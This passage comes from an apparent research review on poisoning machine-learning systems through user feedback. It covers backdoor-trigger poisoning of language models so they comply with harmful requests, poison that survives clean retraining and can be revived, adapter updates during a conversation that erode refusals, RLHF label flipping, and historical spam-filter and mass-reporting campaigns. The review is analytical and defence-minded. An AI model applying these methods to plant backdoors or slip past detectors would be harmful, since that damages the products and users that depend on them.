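The number of poisoned records needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number fell from 90 to 20. They also found that further training can undo much of the attack. After they trained a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 examples that directly corrected the behaviour, it switched to German less than 30 percent of the time. In the Llama experiments, a long run of clean data after the poisoned records brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

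*PoisonBench* (2024), which tested 21 models, found that the effect of an attack on preference tuning grew predictably with the share of poisoned data. This does not necessarily contradict the claim above. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind did not examine what happens when the mix of clean and poisoned data changes. In a dataset of fixed size, doubling the share of poisoned examples also doubles their number, so either could have caused the effect.

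In their experiment with fake financial news, Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and ordinary records separately. They ran 240 training runs for each combination.

| Ordinary records | Poisoned records | Poisoned share | False headline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0% | 26.75% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 33% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% | 73% |

Five times as much ordinary feedback reduced the attack's gain from about 58 percentage points to 41. The number of poisoned votes clearly mattered more than their share, but Hillel and colleagues slightly understate the effect of the extra feedback when they say it did little to mitigate the attack. Even the larger dataset had only 11,000 records, far fewer than a major chatbot could collect, so extending the result to millions of ratings would be a guess.

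An attacker's share of the feedback on a given subject probably matters more than their share of all feedback. Someone who supplies 250 of the 260 ratings about an obscure company faces almost no opposition, even if the full dataset contains 100 million ratings. To spread a false claim about Apple, the same person might have to outvote thousands of people.

An attacker's share of all votes still matters because a fixed number of poisoned records has to reach the training set, and developers often train on only a small part of what they collect. If a company picked one rated conversation in a thousand at random, an attacker would have to submit about 250,000 votes to get 250 into training. Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by placing their poisoned examples directly in the training data.

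### How many flipped votes would be enough?

Some attackers can't choose the prompts either. A paid annotator, for example, may receive a prompt with two finished answers and choose the better one. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of these choices that an annotator would have to reverse to change the model in a given way.

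Kusaka and colleagues treat the reward model as a weighted sum of a few thousand numerical features of each answer. When the dataset is much larger than the number of features, many different sets of reversed choices lead to exactly the same reward model, so an attacker can look for the smallest set. The analysis also gives a lower limit on how many choices an attacker must reverse to produce the intended reward model, which holds if the features stay fixed during training.

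They tried their method on an existing attack that reverses 5 percent of choices to make a model write longer answers. On two public datasets, it cut the number of reversals by 8 to 30 percent. On a small dataset, with fewer examples than the model had features, it didn't reduce the number at all. The attack with fewer reversals was sometimes weaker. Where the reduction was largest, the models' answers became 27 percent longer, compared with 55 percent under the original attack.

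Even that attack would be a lot of work for one person. The dataset had 160,800 pairs, so 5 percent is about 8,000 reversed choices, and reducing that by 30 percent still leaves about 5,600. The method also assumes that the attacker has access to the whole dataset and knowledge of how the reward model represents answers, which an ordinary user lacks.

The contrast with the trigger experiments makes sense because making a model write longer answers to everyone means changing a general habit, which honest users' feedback also influences. That feedback doesn't counteract teaching the model what to do after a phrase nobody else uses, so an attacker acting alone should do best with a narrow and obscure target.

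### What nobody has shown on a commercial chatbot

None of these studies sent misleading votes to a live chatbot and then found the effect in its next version. Hillel and colleagues could not train GPT-5 and used it only to test whether they could draw out the answers an attacker would want to reward. Souly and colleagues did train a commercial model, but they uploaded their own dataset and changed only their own copy. Neither test used the feedback system that ordinary users share.

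Several steps between a vote and a new release therefore remain untested. The attacker's conversations would have to get through the company's sampling and filtering, and the votes would need enough weight relative to its other training signals. The effect would then have to show up in open-ended answers and still pass the checks before release. Companies disclose too little about these steps for outsiders to estimate the overall chance of success.

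It is also unclear how the attack would work on the largest models. *PoisonBench* found that larger models were not automatically more resistant, but it did not test commercial feedback systems. A more capable model might learn a false claim from fewer examples, but it might also be better at recognising that the claim conflicts with what it has already learned.

An outside researcher can't easily test whether one user's votes alone can change a deployed model. A successful experiment would alter a product that other people rely on, and a failed one wouldn't show whether the votes had no effect or were never used in training. A company could run the test safely by training two private copies of a model, one on ordinary feedback and the other on ordinary feedback plus votes from staff accounts promoting a harmless invented fact. It could then ask both copies the kind of open question a customer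 would ask. Hillel and colleagues told the major providers about the weakness, but no company has published a test of this kind.

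## Does repeated updating help an attacker?

Repeated updating helps an attacker who keeps attacking, especially one who supplies a large share of the data. It adds little for an attacker who supplies only a small share, and it usually works against one who attacks only once. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and systems far simpler than a chatbot. Two experiments from 2026 tested related questions on language models, but neither retrained a shared model many times on feedback from the public.

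### What changes when training repeats

Repeated updates let an attacker query each new version, drop whatever failed and choose when to submit more poisoned feedback. With a single training run, the attacker has to prepare all of it in advance and hope it works. Cursor's pace of about five hours per version could allow more than 30 attempts a week, compared with one a month under monthly releases.

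An attacker can't easily measure progress, because a chatbot's user sees answers and not probabilities. If one round of poisoning raised the chance of a false answer from 1 to 2 percent, the attacker would need roughly 2,300 answers from each version to tell this apart from luck by the usual statistical standards. The developer will probably also have changed other things between the two versions, so a measured increase might not be due to the poisoning.

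Repeated updating also lets an attacker build on earlier progress. Consider again a model with only two possible answers, where the attacker can reward the wanted answer only when it appears. Suppose its probability $p$ starts at 1 percent, nobody else rates these answers, and each thumbs-up raises the model's score for the wanted answer by $0.1\,(1-p)$. Raising $p$ to 50 percent then takes about 56 thumbs-ups. If the attacker has to collect them all on answers from the original model, that takes about 5,600 attempts. If the developer updates the model after every vote, the wanted answer appears more often as the attack proceeds, and about 1,100 attempts are enough. With real update cycles, the number would fall somewhere in between.

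But honest users keep supplying feedback, and training on it can undo the change. Souly and colleagues saw this when they gave poisoned models more clean data. Each release is also another chance for the developer to notice the attack and go back to an earlier version.

Whether repeated updating helps an attacker depends largely on which model each update starts from. If training continues from the previous version, the earlier poison is already in the parameters. If the developer starts again from a clean model, the poison survives only if the poisoned records are still in the training data.

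### How far a moving average can drift

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far gradual poisoning can shift a simple learning system. The system, which protects a web server, represents each request as a point, keeps an average of normal traffic, and raises an alarm when a new point is too far from that average. The points it accepts then update the average, so an attacker can send requests that lie just inside the limit and slowly pull the average towards something the system would once have flagged.

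A one-dimensional example shows how this works. A running average $c$ starts at 0 and rejects any point farther than $T$ from its current value. Honest points all lie at 0. Attackers supply a share $a$ of the points and always submit the largest value the filter will accept, $c + T$. Each of their points pulls the average up in proportion to $T$, while each honest point pulls it down in proportion to $c$. The average stops moving when the two pulls balance:

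$$a\,T = (1-a)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{a}{1-a}\,T.$$

With 10 percent of the points, the attackers can move the average to $0.11T$, and with 40 percent they can move it to $0.67T$. Continuing for longer at the same share doesn't move it any further. At 50 percent it reaches $T$. Beyond $T$, the honest points are too far from the average, so the filter rejects them and they no longer pull it back.

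Training only once provides a baseline for measuring how much of this comes from repetition. If the developer accepts points within $T$ of the original average, the attackers submit $T$, and the new average is $aT$.

| Attackers' share | Average after one training run | Average after many updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0100T | 0.0101T |
| 10% | 0.10T | 0.11T |
| 40% | 0.40T | 0.67T |
| 50% | 0.50T | T |
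| 60% | 0.60T | No limit |

Repeated updating gives almost no extra help to an attacker who supplies 1 percent of the data. It helps most when a group supplies about half the data, because the group can then take control of the filter. Few attackers could supply that much of a large chatbot's feedback, except on an obscure subject.

In the example, the damage lasts only if the attackers stay until the average passes $T$. If they leave earlier, honest points bring the average back towards 0. Once it has passed $T$, the filter rejects every honest point, so the average stays where it is after the attackers leave, until someone resets it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) makes a similar distinction between weak defences, which a few poisoned examples can defeat, and strong ones, which withstand any number of poisoned examples.

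Attackers also need fewer poisoned points if the program gives less weight to old data. Suppose they control all the incoming data and the average starts from 1,000 points. If old points lose influence as new ones arrive, so that the average always reflects about 1,000 points, moving it by $3T$ takes 3,000 poisoned points. If old points keep their full weight, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the same shift takes at least 19,000. But the program then also adapts slowly to genuine changes in the data. Developers who favour recent data, as Meta did for its chat characters, give up some protection against poisoning.

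Kloft and Laskov tested their formula on real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. It predicted that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic, depending on the kind of attack. These shares are fairly low because the malicious requests started only slightly outside the limit. For one attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2 percent, a simulated attacker succeeded with 16 percent of the traffic and failed with 14 percent.

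These percentages don't apply to chatbots. A language model can change on one subject while staying the same on others, and honest users don't all give the same feedback. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker always knows the program's exact state. But a filter that learns from the data it accepts is a danger for chatbots too. If a developer uses the latest model to decide which feedback looks normal, poison that gets through once can make similar poison look normal next time.

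### Choosing when to attack

The order of the data hardly affects a plain average that weights old and new data equally, but it strongly affects most systems that learn step by step. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) studied simple classifiers that update after every example. The attacker could alter a limited number of examples in a stream of 400. They used four datasets, including handwritten digits and a collection of spam. Attacks that exploited the order of the stream did more damage than attacks that ignored it.

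The best time to alter examples depended on the attacker's goal. If the classifier kept adjusting substantially to new examples, attackers who cared only about the final model did best by altering examples near the end, when little clean data remained to undo the damage. Attackers who wanted every version along the way to perform badly generally did best by altering a block of examples early and then more at intervals. If the classifier's adjustments shrank quickly, early examples mattered most to both kinds of attacker.

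For someone poisoning a chatbot, this suggests submitting feedback just before the developer stops collecting data for a release, but users don't normally know when that is. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker, by contrast, knows the whole stream in advance, including everything that honest people will submit.

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) dropped that assumption. Its attacker sees the current model and the data so far, but has to guess what will come next. In one test, the victim was a program that sorts numbers into two groups and tracks the centre of each. Honest data would move the centres to −1 and +1, but the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Zhang and colleagues scored each attacker by combining how far the centres were from these targets with how much the attacker had altered the data, so lower scores were better.

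| Attacker | Total cost after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current step only | 3,372 |
| Plans 100 steps ahead | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

An attacker who planned ahead did almost as well without knowing the future as with it, and much better than one who didn't plan. The planner made large changes early and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. Zhang and colleagues found much the same in ten tests on real data, where attackers who considered only the current step did barely better than no attack.

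In the running-average example, by contrast, attackers do best by always pushing as hard as they can, because pushing carries no penalty. A real attacker risks losing accounts with every suspicious vote, so planning should matter more. However, the attacker in this study can rewrite every incoming record, including other people's, and knows exactly how the victim updates. A chatbot's user has neither advantage, so the study is better evidence for the value of planning than for the number of votes an attack would need.

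### Misleading a system that chooses what to show

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options, such as news articles to display, and learns from the reward each choice brings, such as a click. It mostly picks options that have done well, but sometimes tries others in case they are better.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can make two popular bandit algorithms choose a poor option almost every time. The attacker lowers the rewards of the other options until their averages fall below that of the poor one. The algorithm then rarely tries the other options, so the attacker rarely has to act again. In a simulation with two options and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm picked the worse option 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it.

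The attacker's total change to the rewards grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million would only about double it. Raising the poor option's own rewards would require a far larger total change, because the attacker would have to do so nearly every round.

The formula behind one of these algorithms, UCB (upper confidence bound), explains why the effect lasts. In round $t$, UCB picks the option with the highest value of

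$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is option $i$'s average reward so far, $N_i$ is how often the algorithm has tried it, and $\sigma$ measures how much rewards vary. The second term is a bonus for options with few trials. It grows very slowly with time. Suppose an option has 20 recorded rewards and its average is $3\sigma$ below the target's. If the target's average holds steady, the bonus can't close that gap before round $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

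Later work reduced how much the theoretical attack must alter the rewards. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, lowered the total change to about the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds and proved that an attacker can do hardly any better. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) extended such attacks to algorithms designed for rewards that an adversary may choose.

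Jun and colleagues' attacker is unrealistically powerful, since it intercepts every reward and can change it by any amount, and no real user can edit thousands of other customers' ratings. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies an attacker who can only add fake ratings within the normal range, as someone with fake accounts could. The fake ratings can be for options that the algorithm hasn't just shown. The attack still works on several standard algorithms, and the number of fake ratings it needs grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It also works when the fake ratings are added in limited batches spread over time. However, the proof assumes that the lowest possible rating is well below the target's true average.

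A language model trained on reactions to its own output resembles a bandit algorithm in that its output determines what people can react to. If attackers taught Cursor Tab to stop making a useful kind of suggestion, programmers could no longer accept it, so the model would stop receiving honest feedback in its favour. An attack that suppresses a behaviour might therefore last a long time. A planted false answer, by contrast, attracts more honest objections as it becomes more common, because more people see it and some of them will object.

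The logarithmic cost itself doesn't carry over to language models. A bandit algorithm keeps separate records for a few options, whereas feedback on one prompt can change a language model's answers to many other prompts.

### Poisoning successive stages of training

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens to poison when a language model is trained further. They used four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which first learned to imitate example answers and then went through DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model. The attacker wanted the models to obey harmful requests whenever a certain phrase appeared.

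Poisoning 90 examples, or 2 percent of the refusals in the first stage, made the attack succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Clean training in the next stage, with either DPO or reinforcement learning, brought the success rate back to nearly zero, so a developer testing the finished model would conclude that the poison was gone.

But it had left a trace that later poison could use. The results for the smallest model, with DPO as the second stage, show this:

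| Refusals poisoned in the first stage | Pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a fixed budget does better by splitting it between the stages. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they add percentages of two different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples differs between cases. The gain from 92.8 to 100 percent is also small, and the last row shows that a bad split can do much worse than poisoning DPO alone. The table does suggest that poison matters more when it is recent.

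Combining poisoned stages mattered more when the second stage was reinforcement learning. On the larger models, poisoning only the first stage or only the reward model's data achieved little, but poisoning both worked. Even the combined attack failed on the smallest model. Sanderson and colleagues also tested a clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages on an 8-billion-parameter model. It largely removed the effect of the first stage's poison, and the poisoned reward model could no longer restore it.

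They also tested two independent attackers with different trigger phrases. When a prompt contained both phrases, the later attacker's poison dominated, so uncoordinated attackers would not necessarily strengthen each other.

This is the closest of these experiments to repeated updating, but each stage used a different training method, whereas a product may repeat the same one many times. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attacker also had the advantages of writing the harmful answers and using a rare trigger phrase. The finding that one clean update can hide an earlier attack without fully removing it probably applies to products too, so an attacker may have less work to do the second time.

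### Poisoning a model during a conversation

Test-time learning is an extreme form of repeated updating that changes a model's parameters while someone is using it. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a chat service trains a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, on each message the user sends. The adapter affects the rest of the conversation, after which the service discards it.

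Feng and colleagues tested whether this learning makes a model easier to manipulate than the conversation alone would. They sent 100 series of 12 messages to four models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each series ended in a harmful request, and each model received every series twice, once with updates and once without. In the runs with updates, the model learned from the first 11 messages but not from the final request. Another language model judged whether the final answer gave substantial help.

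| Average over four models | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one answer | 34.25% | 47.25% |
| Success in at least one of ten answers | 43.75% | 66% |

Updating therefore added 13 percentage points in the first case and 22.25 in the second. To check whether the content of the messages caused the increase, Feng and colleagues had the models answer the same messages but trained the adapters on other text, and most of the increase disappeared. The updates did not consistently strengthen two other types of attack conversation.

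The attack still depended mostly on the conversation itself. When one of the models received only the final request, without the earlier messages, the attack succeeded 1 percent of the time with the original parameters and 8 percent with the adapted ones. With the adapted parameters, requests from other conversations succeeded 2.1 percent of the time. A detector that looked for a general weakening of the model's safety missed all 73 successful attacks on this model, probably because the change was so narrow. Screening the messages flagged all 100 attacks before the final request.

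The experiment shows that a few small updates on one person's messages can weaken a model's refusals, but not that this person can affect other users, because the adapter is discarded when the conversation ends and its effect barely extends to other requests. The risk would be greater if a service kept one adapter for all its users. An attacker's messages would then be mixed with everyone else's, and Feng and colleagues did not test whether they would still weaken refusals.

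## What do false reports do to spam filters and moderation systems?

Email providers and social networks have dealt with dishonest user feedback for much longer than chatbot companies have. Spammers have organised huge numbers of false "not spam" votes, and political groups have used false complaints to get critics suspended from Facebook. The companies have published useful accounts of these attacks but rarely disclose how many succeeded.

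### How a report becomes a label

An email provider can store messages that users mark as spam as examples of spam, and messages they move out of the junk folder as examples of legitimate mail. It then retrains its filter on these examples. A single report changes little, and Microsoft (2010) explains in an account of its webmail service Hotmail that the filter needed many more to reclassify a message.

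When a user reports a post or account on a social network, software or a human reviewer decides whether it breaks the platform's rules. The platform may immediately remove the post or suspend the account, and it may later use the decision to train a classifier.

A false report is one that knowingly mislabels content. Who gains from it depends on the direction of the error.

| False report | Error it is meant to cause | Who gains |
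|---|---|---|
| Spam marked as legitimate | The filter lets spam through | The spammer |
| Legitimate mail marked as spam | The filter hides wanted mail | A competitor of the sender |
| Harmless post reported as abuse | The platform removes the post or suspends its author | A political opponent or business rival |

People can see and report spam in their inbox, but they may never learn that a filter has hidden a message they wanted. *Reverse Bayesian Poisoning* (2017) describes how an attacker could exploit this in an online election by training a voter's spam filter to hide emails from the voting system.

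### Poisoning a filter with real spam

An attacker can corrupt a spam filter without making any false reports. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using SpamBayes, a free filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. In their scenario, an organisation regularly retrains one filter on all its staff's mail. The attacker sends the staff spam filled with words that people use in legitimate mail, and the organisation correctly labels it as spam.

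SpamBayes gives each word $w$ a score based on how often it has appeared in the two kinds of mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate emails that contain it. A word that is equally common in both scores 0.5. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines up to 150 of the most informative scores into one score for the whole email. By default, it labels an email legitimate if it scores 0.15 or less, spam if it scores above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

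Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, and the word "invoice" appears in 50 legitimate emails and 5 spam emails. The word's score is 0.09, so the filter treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. If the attacker adds 101 spam emails that contain the word, its score rises to 0.68 and it becomes a sign of spam. The same attack on a word that appears in half of all legitimate mail and 40 percent of spam would raise its score only from 0.44 to 0.45. The attack therefore works mainly on less common words, for which the filter has little other evidence.

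Nelson and colleagues put tens of thousands of words into each attack email. The realistic word list that worked best was the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, because it included slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. When the attacker controlled 1 percent of the training emails, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. Most people would stop using such a filter and would then see all the spam.

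The figure of 1 percent understates the attack's size because the attack emails were very long. When they made up 2 percent of the emails, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on the length of training emails would have made the attack much harder.

An attacker who wants to block a specific email needs fewer words. For example, a contractor could try to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending the customer spam that mentions the rival's name, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 legitimate emails, using 300 attack emails against a filter trained on 5,000 messages. When the attacker correctly guessed 30 percent of the words in the target email, the filter changed its classification of 60 percent of the targets.

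They also tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, trains a small filter with and without each new email and discards the email if it causes too many mistakes on a set of test messages. It caught every email from the broad attack and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it couldn't tell the narrow attack from ordinary spam, because the test messages didn't include the bid that the attacker wanted to block.

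The second defence adjusted the cut-offs between legitimate, unsure and spam to fit the scores in the training data. The filter then stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all real spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1 percent of the emails. Users would have had to sort the unsure mail themselves.

### False votes at Hotmail and Gmail

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several companies for allegedly cheating Hotmail's spam filter. It had already sued Mizhen over spam in 2003. Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, the complaint alleged that they moved up to 200,000 messages a day out of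 junk folders. At one message every three seconds, that would take about 20 people working eight hours a day, or fewer if they could move messages in batches.

The votes also helped to deceive Microsoft's staff. An associate of Mizhen allegedly told the company that the messages couldn't be spam because so many people had moved them to their inboxes, and Microsoft unblocked them. These are Microsoft's allegations, and Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment, but Microsoft had little reason to make up a story about its own mistake. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) presented the case as a warning to anyone who builds filters that learn from users.

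Spammers can hijack existing accounts instead of opening new ones. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. This kept the spammers' computers off the provider's block list for longer. A hijacked account may have years of normal activity, so checking for new accounts wouldn't catch it.

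Ramachandran and colleagues instead looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike. Their method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, nearly ten times as many as earlier methods of this kind, with a false positive rate of 0.17 percent. If that rate is the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, a provider with 100 million honest users would flag 170,000 of them. Ignoring those users' votes would do little harm, but suspending their accounts would do a lot.

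Gmail has faced similar campaigns. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Google's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that people repeatedly attack systems trained on user feedback, but Bursztein does not say how many accounts or votes were involved or whether any attempt changed the filter.

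Bursztein recommends three protections. The first is to limit how much of the training data can come from a few users or internet addresses, either with a cap or by giving each additional report from the same user less weight. Suppose a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. A thousand reports from one account would then count as about 7.5, while a thousand accounts with one report each would still count as 1,000. Bursztein acknowledges that limits on each account encourage attackers to get more accounts, which they can buy on a busy black market.

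The other two protections test the retrained filter before release. The developer can run the old and new filters on the same mail to see how much their decisions differ, and can require the new one to classify a carefully chosen set of spam and legitimate mail correctly. These tests should catch a broad attack, but a narrow one might change too few decisions for anyone to notice.

### Mass reporting on social networks

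Groups also use false reports to silence people. Meta calls this mass reporting and defines it as a coordinated effort to get accounts or content wrongly taken down. Meta began developing a policy against it in early 2021. That July it removed E47, a Vietnamese Facebook group that mobilised its members to report posts they disliked, according to VOI's *Facebook Removes Network Of Accounts Used To Report Posts From Anti-government Activists*.

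In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a separate network in Vietnam. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes how its members targeted critics of the government with hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints. Most came from people's real accounts or duplicates of them. Some members also set up fake accounts in a target's name and reported the real account as the fake. One activist, Nguyen Van Dai, told Radio Free Asia that false reports had got his account suspended five times that year, for about a month each time (*Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*).

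Meta found a similar operation in Indonesia a few months later. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages that falsely accused people, mostly Wahhabi Muslims, of offences such as terrorism, hate speech and impersonation. When posting about their targets, members replaced letters with numbers so that searches for the targets' names would miss the posts. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) describes an operation in Bolivia in which people linked to the government and the ruling party combined mass reporting with fake accounts that praised the government.

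Such attacks have continued. In Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026), a Bangladeshi activist says an account threatened to take down a whole page unless certain posts were removed. Within two days, about seven of the page's posts had received false copyright claims. Meta accepted the claims, removed the posts and then suspended the page. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia* (2026) summarises allegations that organised groups have done the same to Ethiopian creators on TikTok.

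Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* examined the cases of five Bangladeshi journalists and activists who lost their Facebook accounts on 21 and 22 May 2026, shortly after strangers contacted them. In three cases Meta cited sexual solicitation. A group that supports Bangladesh's former ruling party claimed responsibility for a broader campaign of takedowns. Dismislab found online tutorials for a method that matched what the victims described, but it couldn't establish whether abusive reports caused the suspensions or whether software made the decisions. Meta did not answer its questions.

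Attackers don't always need reports to get someone punished. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, says Instagram suspended about twenty accounts of independent media, journalists and activists in January 2026. Some Serbian news outlets also suddenly gained many followers that month, as they had in an earlier attack. Bursztein had warned companies not to assume that people who receive fake likes bought them.

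### A penalty is not the same as training

These cases show that false reports can get people punished, but not that any moderation classifier learned to treat similar posts as abusive. Nguyen Van Dai's suspensions, for example, could have happened even if Facebook had never trained a classifier on user reports.

A wrongful suspension harms one person and their audience, and the platform can lift it once it recognises the mistake. But if a classifier learns from the false reports, it may make the same mistake about people whom nobody reported, and lifting one suspension won't correct the classifier. Hotmail's system was open to both kinds of harm because votes trained the filter and also led Microsoft to unblock a particular sender.

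One false report can have both effects. If a moderator wrongly upholds a complaint and the platform adds that decision to its training data, the classifier is trained on the attacker's claim as a confirmed violation. If the platform overturns the decision on appeal, it also needs to correct the training record, or the error will remain in the next version of the classifier.

The safety classifiers that protect chatbots face the same risk. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can poison these classifiers when developers automatically retrain them on attacks seen in deployment.

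### What platforms do about false reporters

A platform can give less weight to reports from people whose reports are often wrong. In August 2018 *The Washington Post* reported that Facebook had begun scoring users' trustworthiness from 0 to 1, partly because some people were reporting true news stories as false. If fact-checkers agreed that a story was false, Facebook could give more weight to future reports from the person who had flagged it. Facebook denied that it kept a single reputation score for each person.

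A simple formula shows how such a score might work. If a platform has upheld $u$ of someone's $n$ reports, it could give their next report a weight of

$$\frac{u+1}{n+2}.$$

Someone with 9 of 10 reports upheld gets a weight of 0.83, and someone with 1 of 20 upheld gets 0.09. A new account gets 0.5, so a thousand new accounts would have as much weight as 600 people with 9 of 10 reports upheld. Lowering the starting weight would reduce the influence of honest newcomers as well as attackers. An attacker who hijacks an account with a good record also gets the weight its owner earned.

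The score also depends on an independent source of correct verdicts. Facebook could compare reports about news with fact-checkers' findings, but Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025. If a platform counts a report as accurate whenever the post is removed, an attacker who gets posts wrongly removed will earn a better score.

Platforms can also combine all reports about one post into a single case. The thousandth report then adds nothing unless it contains new information, so a large group loses most of its advantage. But a platform that ignores the number of reports may respond more slowly when many strangers independently notice something dangerous. One compromise is to let the number of reports determine how soon a reviewer looks at a post, but not what the reviewer decides.

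Human review works best when the post itself contains the evidence. A reviewer can read a post and see that it doesn't support terrorism, however many people say it does. But the reviewer can't tell from a video who owns the copyright, or from two accounts with the same name and photograph which one belongs to the real person. The groups in Vietnam, Indonesia and Bangladesh all made claims that reviewers couldn't check just by looking at the content.

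Review is also expensive, and Meta has been replacing some of it with software. Dismislab quotes a March 2026 announcement in which Meta said its AI systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Even if that is true on average, attackers can target the remaining mistakes. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people whose accounts are wrongly banned can often appeal only to AI.

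The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, addresses several of these problems. National regulators can give an organisation the status of "trusted flagger" if it has shown expertise in detecting illegal content and is independent of the platforms. Platforms must deal with its notices first. If the organisation submits many inaccurate notices, platforms must tell the regulator, which can investigate and withdraw the status.

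The act also requires platforms to stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning and for a reasonable period. They must consider how many unfounded notices the person sent, what share of the total these were, how serious the abuse was and, if possible, what the person intended. Small companies are mostly exempt. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome of users' appeals against decisions, so platforms can't leave these entirely to software.

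These rules should stop a persistent individual more easily than a network. If 2,000 people each send one false notice, none of them has done so frequently. The rules concern how platforms handle notices and appeals, so they also don't prevent a platform from training on a notice it wrongly accepted.

### From spam votes to chatbot ratings

The history of spam suggests that some people would find feedback poisoning worth the labor. If Microsoft's allegations were right, spammers paid workers to click "not spam" all day because the mail they got through was worth more than the wages. Companies already plant instructions in chatbots' memories to promote their products, so some would probably also pay for thumbs-ups if they knew this worked. They could use the same kinds of bought or hijacked accounts as spammers.

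A spammer has advantages that someone rating a chatbot lacks. The spammer writes the email, while the rater usually has to work with answers the chatbot wrote. A spammer can also send a test message to their own account and see at once whether it reaches the inbox, but a rater has to wait for the next version of the chatbot. False complaints on social networks differ from chatbot ratings too, because most were meant to get a particular person punished, and a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer doesn't suspend anyone's account.

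Chatbot ratings are harder to protect in other ways. A spammer sends nearly the same email to thousands of people, so the provider can compare suspicious votes with other recipients' votes. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and often only one person rates it. Reviewers can also judge spam more easily than a conversation. Crowdworkers disagreed with about half of the thumbs-downs that people gave BlenderBot 3. A score based on how often reviewers agree with a user would therefore penalise many honest people, unless the developer collected a long record for each user or checked only ratings that concern plain facts.

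## Can users poison a model as a form of protest?

Researchers using real résumés have shown that a small, well-organised group can teach a simple classifier an association that the group chooses. Nobody has shown that protesters have changed the parameters of a commercial chatbot. In the best-known case of 2026, a search engine's AI feature displayed a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, but the claim almost certainly came from a web page and not from the feature's training.

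### Three kinds of data leverage

Companies that train on users' data need those users to keep supplying it. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways the public can use this dependence. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply data meant to make the company's model worse. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor.

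People did all of these things before ChatGPT existed. Some unhappy Reddit users moved to the rival sites Voat and Snapzu in 2015. Uber and Lyft drivers have given false information about their availability. The browser tool AdNauseam clicks every advert a person sees, which makes the record of that person's clicks useless.

Vincent and colleagues compare the three methods roughly as follows:

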